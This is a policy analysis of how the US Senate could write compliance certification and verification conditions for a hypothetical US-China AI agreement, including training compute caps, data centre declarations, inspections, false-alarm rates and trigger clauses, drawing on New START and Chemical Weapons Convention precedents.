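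The US government could require Anthropic to show it everything, and could put the secret parts in a classified annex, as it already does with arms control findings. Showing the same material to a Chinese inspector would be riskier. In 1997 the Senate worried that international chemical inspectors might leak a company's trade secrets, and an AI company has more to lose because a rival could use a stolen training method immediately. The United States would probably give foreign inspectors less access than METR received, and China would probably do the same.

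The value of the tests is also in doubt. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that new models' abilities are becoming harder to measure. An evaluator who fails to find a dangerous ability may have used a poor test or not known how to get the model to perform at its best.

A president could certify that a company had carried out the agreed tests on the model it released, if inspectors had enough access. Certifying that the model was safe would be a much larger claim, and the test results might not support it. An agreement that required a single certification for both would have the same fault as the Iran nuclear law, under which a president could refuse to certify without revealing which part he doubted.

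### Human control of military decisions

The United States and China have said more about human control than about the other four commitments. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). On 20 November, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that he ranked this among the trip's main achievements.

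The governments published no joint text, and Bessent's own words leave the scope unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that advanced AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an order might break the first rule but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

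There is no defined obligation with which a president could certify compliance. He could certify that the leaders had discussed the subject, or that American forces follow a stated policy. A certification about American policy would be as easy to make as most of Clinton's in April 1997, but senators would learn nothing about China from it.

A treaty could settle the definitions, but American agencies would still have very little to observe. A missile battery looks the same from a satellite whether an officer or a computer gave the order to fire. Agencies might learn something from captured manuals, intercepted messages or defectors, and they could also watch military exercises. An army that planned to let AI run its operations would need to practise, as Nitze said troops with hidden missiles would. But an exercise run by AI might look much like one run by a human.

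A country could also comply in form only. If software proposes 200 targets an hour and one officer approves them all, the officer takes part in every decision without controlling any of them. Agencies could detect this only if they knew how long the officer spent on each target, what information the officer saw and how often he or she refused. Even if human control was real in peacetime, commanders could change a setting to remove the approval step once a war began. The United States would have no warning, so the commitment could not meet the standard of effective verification that the Senate applied to nuclear treaties.

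### What is an alarm worth?

Monitoring of any of these commitments will sometimes miss a violation and sometimes report one that did not happen. An invented example shows how both errors affect a certification. Suppose that a country violates an AI agreement in 10% of years. American monitoring catches 70% of the violations, and it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the years in which the country complies. Over 1,000 such years, the results would be:

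| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country violates | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Country complies | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Of the 115 alarms, 70 are correct, or 61%. The other 45 are false, even though the monitoring is wrong in only 5% of clean years, because clean years are nine times as common as years with violations. Of the 885 years without an alarm, 855 are clean, or 97%.

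After an alarm, the president should not certify that the country is complying. A finding of violation would also be premature, because it would be wrong about four times in ten and could start a series of sanctions and demands. The president should instead report being unable to certify compliance, and describe the evidence and what the agencies are doing to check it. Senators would then know that the president refused because of an alarm, not just a lack of information.

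A second source of evidence would then help a great deal. If it were as accurate as the first and completely independent of it, a second alarm would raise the chance of a violation from 61% to 96%. If the second source found nothing, the chance would fall to 33%. Two analyses of the same satellite images would not be independent, because they could share a mistake.

If American agencies find no violation in a given year, there is a 97% chance that the country complied. It would comply in 90% of years anyway, so monitoring adds only seven points. The president could truthfully certify that the agencies had found no violation. Certifying that the country was complying would usually be correct too, but a president who did so after each of ten such years would have about a 29% chance of being wrong at least once.

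Certifying that the monitoring was effective, as New START's condition 2 required, would be harder to defend even in a quiet year. The agencies miss three violations in ten. That might be acceptable if the missed violations are small, such as a late declaration, but not if they include a secret training run that gives the country a lasting military advantage.

All these results assume that the country cheats in 10% of years. If it cheated in half of them, 93% of alarms from the same monitoring would be right, but only 76% of years without an alarm would be free of cheating. Nobody has a record from which to estimate the rate of cheating on AI agreements, so officials would have to guess, and those who distrust the rival most would guess high. A president who certifies compliance should therefore also tell the Senate how likely the agencies think it is that they would have detected a violation.

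## How might compliance conditions for an AI agreement be written?

No AI treaty has reached the Senate, so nobody has had to write compliance conditions for one. But on 23 September 2026, the day before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Washington, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland urged Trump to negotiate a formal AI agreement with China. They asked for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in AI development, and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on ways to verify nuclear limits.

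Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had argued against such a deal in May. In a letter reproduced in his office's *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight to address emerging national security risks* (2026), he wrote that China had a long history of breaking its commitments and that an AI agreement would be harder to monitor than a nuclear one. A treaty's supporters would need votes from some senators who share his doubts, and conditions are the usual way to win them.

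Neither letter proposes that the president certify anything to Congress. The model clauses here are inferred from the treaty record and apply to a hypothetical agreement.

### An invented agreement

Suppose that the United States and China agree to the following:

- Neither country will allow a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations.
- Each will declare every data centre with computing capacity equal to 10,000 or more H100 chips, and will update its list every 90 days.
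- Each may inspect the other's declared data centres, and may ask at short notice to inspect a suspected undeclared one.

The second number is roughly the limit of what intelligence agencies could find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that agencies could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100s, that it is unclear whether they could locate sites with 1,000, and that sites with fewer than 100 would likely be quite difficult to find.

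But a data centre slightly too small to declare could break the cap in about a month. At the speed per chip used in the Horinger calculation, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 H100s would extend that to more than nine months, but American agencies might not find sites of that size. The Senate could not fix this problem with a condition, because the treaty itself would let China leave sites below the threshold off the list.

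### A monitoring certification

> Before the agreement enters into force, and every year afterwards, the president shall certify to the Senate whether the United States can detect, within 60 days, (a) an undeclared data centre large enough to require declaration and (b) a training run above the cap. The Director of National Intelligence shall state the agencies' confidence in each judgement.

This clause adapts condition 2 of the New START resolution, which required one certification covering both effective monitoring and "timely warning" of a breakout. An AI agreement needs two separate judgements, because the agencies could be confident of finding large buildings but have little idea what the chips inside are doing. If one certification covered both, a president who could vouch for only one would have to withhold it or sign a statement that was partly false.

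The drafter can require a yes-or-no certification, stated levels of confidence, or both. A yes or no is harder to evade, but a president who wants the treaty would be under pressure to stretch the evidence. With confidence levels, senators would see monitoring weaken before it fails altogether. Baker and colleagues note that even a thorough verification system would support only a probability, such as a 90% chance that a country is complying. The model clause uses both forms and takes its confidence levels from condition 10 of the U.S. Senate resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

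If a compliance condition fails, it will probably be because the agencies report "moderate" confidence every year and senators stop paying attention. A drafter could ask for percentages instead, but the agencies have no record of past AI violations to calculate them from.

### What a demand for high confidence would do

The model clause requires a finding on "whether" the United States can detect violations, so an unfavourable finding would not block the treaty. Sceptical senators might instead forbid ratification until the agencies had high confidence in both judgements.

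Such a demand would strengthen the American negotiators' case for intrusive monitoring. Suppose "high confidence" means a 90% chance of detecting a run above the cap at a declared site, and the sources of evidence are independent. The individual chances in this table are invented.

| Source of evidence | Chance that it detects the run | Combined with the sources above it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | 40% | 40% |
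| Inspections | 60% | 76% |
| Monitoring devices on or near the chips | 70% | 93% |

The combined figure comes from multiplying the chances that each source misses the run (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 7%). On these numbers, American negotiators would have to obtain both inspections and chip monitoring, and could truthfully tell China that the Senate would accept nothing less. In 1988, senators similarly helped secure the right to X-ray Soviet missile canisters by delaying their debate.

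The table covers only declared sites. If China trained the model at a secret site, inspectors and devices elsewhere would leave the chance of detection at 40%. Negotiators would also need to secure chip tracking from the factory onward and a strong right to inspect suspected sites.

The same demand could also make ratification impossible. The draft treaty cites an estimate that engineers need two to five years to develop chip features that a capable government could not secretly defeat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology, but those inspections would have to be more intrusive, and China might refuse them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the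 early 1970s relied instead on satellites and other national technical means. The same paper suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, perhaps by checking randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering with remote monitoring. China might accept that more readily, but it works only if the remote monitoring already exists.

A strict requirement in 2026 would therefore resemble condition 33 of Jesse Helms's 1997 draft, which Richard Lugar said no president could meet. A drafter who wanted to apply pressure without blocking the agreement could accept moderate confidence at first and require a plan with a deadline for raising it. New START's condition 2 required a long-term monitoring plan. However, the deadline could be missed after the United States had accepted the cap and lost its best bargaining position.

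### A compliance report every quarter

> Within 30 days of each update to the list of data centres, the president shall report separately on China's compliance with the declaration rules and with the cap. Each finding shall be "complying", "possible violation", "violation" or "unable to determine". The report shall list every inspection the United States requested and every one China refused. The findings shall be public, but the evidence may be classified.

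This adapts condition 10 of both the New START and chemical weapons resolutions. It adds a category that both lacked, for cases in which the agencies know too little to certify compliance or allege a violation.

Annual reports suited missiles, which Russia could not build and deploy in a month. New START's report covered a calendar year and was due by the end of the following January. If a violation is equally likely on any day of the year, senators would wait an average of seven months for a report covering it. Some researchers estimate that training efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, after seven months a developer would need only about a third as many operations to train an equally capable model. With the quarterly report, the average wait would be 75 days.

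More frequent reports would take more staff time, and the State Department has often missed its deadline for an annual one. The likely failure is that officials would copy the previous quarter's report and change the date. Requiring a short table each quarter and a full assessment each year would reduce that risk. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes regular exchanges between the two governments and perhaps a commitment to contact each other when something urgent happens. A condition could similarly require the president to contact Congress in an emergency.

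The drafter also has to decide what the public may see. If the government published its confidence levels, China would learn which violations American agencies were least likely to notice. Publishing only the finding would avoid this, but outsiders would have to take it on trust, as they did for years with Russia's banned cruise missile. Private analysts could use commercial satellite images to check a public claim about a large new data centre, but not one about a training run.

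### A trigger clause

> If the president or the Director of National Intelligence finds that China has (a) carried out a training run of more than twice the cap, (b) kept an undeclared data centre with more than 20,000 H100s, or (c) refused an inspection for more than 30 days, the president shall inform the Senate within 10 days, seek an explanation and an inspection within 30, and report within 60 on whether the United States should stay in the agreement.

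The new clause is modeled on New START's condition 1 and the chemical weapons resolution's condition 13, but its trigger is very different. Condition 1 depended on a finding that a violation threatened American security, and it went unused when Russia refused inspections. The new clause instead lists the events that trigger it and does not leave the finding to the president alone. A president could still pressure the director, whom the president can fire.

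It is difficult to choose between requiring strict compliance and counting only militarily significant violations. Under a strict standard, a Chinese company that declared a data centre a week late could set off a crisis between the two governments. A military significance standard would be hard to apply because officials do not know how large a training run must be to matter militarily, and the Joint Chiefs would not name a significant quantity even for hidden missiles or nerve agent. The listed events give the president a test that does not require judging military significance, and the quarterly report would still cover smaller breaches.

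The margins allow for errors in measurement, but perhaps not enough. The top of the outside estimate of Huawei's computing capacity at Horinger was almost four times the bottom, so analysts could mistake a legal run for one at twice the cap. Wider margins would reduce false accusations but give China more room to cheat. Even with the margins in the model clause, China could repeatedly train models at 1.9 times the cap without triggering it. A drafter who shared James Baker's concern about patterns of marginal violations could also let smaller breaches trigger the clause if there were, for example, three in two years.

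A compliance condition could treat a refused inspection as a trigger, following a suggestion by Baker and colleagues. An agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and officials could presume that the refusing country was hiding something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

Baker and colleagues also list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, from mild to severe. A government could ask for an explanation, concentrate its monitoring on the suspect site, demand more intrusive access, ask the other country to switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation, or impose partial penalties. The first two require few resources and are reversible, so a condition could make them automatic.

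Automatic withdrawal would be a mistake. In the earlier example of imperfect monitoring, four in ten alarms were false, so a clause that ended the agreement after any alarm would often end it while China was complying. Consultation alone may be too slow, since a site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Switching off the chips would stop a violation at a known site, but a Senate condition cannot oblige China to do it. The treaty itself would have to require it, as the institute's draft does when inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how a country uses its chips. China could then demand the same of American companies.

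If the trigger clause fails, it will probably be because a president sends the reports but skips the diplomacy. Clinton objected to conditions on how he should negotiate, and later presidents seem to have ignored parts of condition 13 without penalty.

### Protecting trade secrets and intelligence

> Before foreign inspectors enter an American data centre, the president shall certify that they cannot copy or remove models, code or training data. Before the United States shares intelligence with the inspectors, the president shall certify that procedures are in place to protect its sources. The president shall report any leak to Congress within 15 days of learning of it.

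Compliance conditions for an AI agreement could draw on conditions 5, 16 and 18 of the chemical weapons resolution. Condition 18 prohibited sending samples from American plants to foreign laboratories. An AI inspector would not need a physical sample, but a copied model would be far more valuable to a rival than a chemical sample. The institute's draft bars inspectors from taking away data or storage devices. It lets officials examine training data only under supervision, with a log of who has seen it.

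Baker and colleagues describe a stricter method, in which a trusted computer analyses the company's records and tells the inspectors only whether the company complied. This protects secrets very well but would be a weak basis for a finding, because senators and Chinese officials would want to know why the answer was no. Inspectors could receive more detail as suspicion grew, but even a few kilobytes might reveal part of a training method.

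China would probably insist on every restriction that the United States placed on inspections, so limiting what Chinese inspectors learn about American companies would also limit what American agencies learn about China. If the Senate required both high confidence in China's compliance and near-total secrecy, the president might be unable to meet either condition without breaking the other. The institute's draft allows less physical access at sites that matter for national security. That would reassure the Pentagon, but China could use the same rule to restrict access to the sites that worry American agencies most.

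It would also be hard to punish a leak. Under condition 16, the United States can withhold half its dues to the OPCW, but an agreement between two countries might not create an organisation that collects dues. Shutting out Chinese inspectors would break the agreement and invite China to shut out American ones. And a company that suspected a leak would struggle to prove that a Chinese competitor had learned a method from an inspector rather than from a hacker, a former employee or its own research.

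### American companies would hold the evidence

To certify that the United States was complying with an AI agreement, the president would need records from the companies that own most of the large AI data centres and decide what to train in them. For nuclear missiles, which the government owns, the president can get the count from the Air Force and the Navy.

> Before ratifying the agreement, the president shall certify that federal law requires every company with a declared data centre to report its large training runs, keep records of them and admit inspectors.

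The Chemical Weapons Convention raised a similar problem, because its inspectors visit private plants. Congress passed an implementing law in 1998, the year after the United States joined, and the Commerce Department issued regulations for companies. The institute's draft cites this as a precedent, along with the Clean Air Act amendments that followed the treaty protecting the ozone layer. It also notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

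An AI agreement could not safely wait a year for such a law, because a company could finish several large training runs in that time. But requiring the law first would give the House a say in whether the treaty took effect, and give the companies another chance to lobby against it.

Some members of Congress want reporting rules with or without a treaty. Banks asked what companies should have to report to the government, and how far officials could rely on voluntary agreements if a company withheld something for financial or political reasons. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would create a federal agency to monitor advanced AI systems throughout their development and set prison terms of up to 20 years for people who break the bill's bans. Banks would be unlikely to vote for that bill, but given his questions, a narrower reporting law might find support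 in both parties.

Even with a law, the president's certification would be only as reliable as the companies' reports. A developer could split one large run into two and claim that each was under the cap. The law could define a run to include all later training of the same model, and require a named executive to sign each report. It would also have to set how long companies keep their data. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might store some sensitive data for only a few days, to limit the damage from a leak. If officials discovered a problem while preparing the quarterly report, companies could already have deleted the relevant records.

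### A cap that has to change

New START's central limits did not change during the treaty's 15 years, but a cap on training compute would have to fall as methods improved, so the Senate would want to know who could lower it. Under the institute's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the cap immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

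The closest precedent for a condition on changes to an AI agreement's caps is condition 23 of the chemical weapons resolution. It gives the president 10 days to notify the Foreign Relations Committee of a proposal to add a substance to the convention's lists of controlled chemicals, and up to 60 days to report on how the addition would affect American industry and security. With a 60-day deadline, the report on a 30-day emergency change to a cap could arrive after the change had expired. The drafter could shorten the deadline to 20 days, but the report might then give a poor estimate of what the new cap would cost American companies.

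Some senators might prefer to vote on every change to the cap. That would protect the Senate's role, but the cap could become too high to be useful while they debated a change. If the president only had to give notice, a series of technical adjustments could turn a modest limit into something close to a ban without another vote.

### An agreement made without the Senate

A president might never send an AI agreement to the Senate, which would then have no resolution of ratification to attach conditions to. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Brookings notes that this was not a formal agreement. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding about military AI, but the two governments published no joint text.

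In condition 25 of the chemical weapons resolution, the Senate declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on American "Armed Forces or armaments" only as treaties. A president could argue that commercial data centres are neither, so an agreement limiting them need not be a treaty. Congress would then have to set compliance conditions by statute, as it did for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

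A group of senators has already asked for a domestic law. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, they told the administration that its process for reviewing advanced models needed "a statutory framework". They also requested an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, as in the model report.

Congress regulates foreign trade, so it could pass a statute that requires the president to certify compliance every 90 days and promises a fast vote on stopping chip exports to China whenever the president fails to do so. A condition in a resolution of ratification cannot easily do this. The threat would be useful only while China still wanted American chips. No member of Congress appears to have proposed such a statute, though the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has separately pressed Trump to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

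The main obstacle is that the president could veto the law. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He would have little reason to accept new reporting duties on an agreement he had made alone.

### Would such conditions help or harm an agreement?

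Supporters of an AI agreement could welcome these conditions. Sceptical senators might vote for a treaty if they knew they would receive regular evidence about China. The intelligence agencies would have a legal reason to spend money on monitoring AI, and officials would have to say plainly which promises they could not check. An administration might also negotiate more carefully if it knew the president would have to sign a certification about the result.

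The argument against frequent reports is that each one gives opponents a new occasion to attack the agreement. House Republicans introduced a bill the day after the State Department accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014, and Trump used a certification deadline to denounce the Iran deal. If each report had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years would be 23% with annual reports and 64% with quarterly reports.

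This objection is a good reason to separate possible violations from proven ones, and to let officials check an alarm before they publish a finding. It is a weaker reason to have no reports, because opponents already cite China's record, and without official findings they would rely on leaks and rumours, which are harder to correct. But the objection is stronger for AI than it was for missiles, because the evidence will be less certain and Congress will have less experience judging it.

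Banks's own proposal would avoid much of the problem. He suggested that the United States discuss an AI policy with China only if the policy would be worth adopting alone, even if China cheated. The Chemical Weapons Convention would have passed that test, since the United States was destroying its chemical weapons anyway. A requirement that American companies declare their large data centres to the government might pass it too. A false alarm about Chinese cheating would do little damage, because the policy would still be worth keeping.

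Anyone who thinks, as Banks does, that the United States must stay ahead of China would probably conclude that a cap on training compute fails the test. The cap's value to them would depend on whether China complied, so they would want the strictest certification for the promise that American agencies are least able to check.
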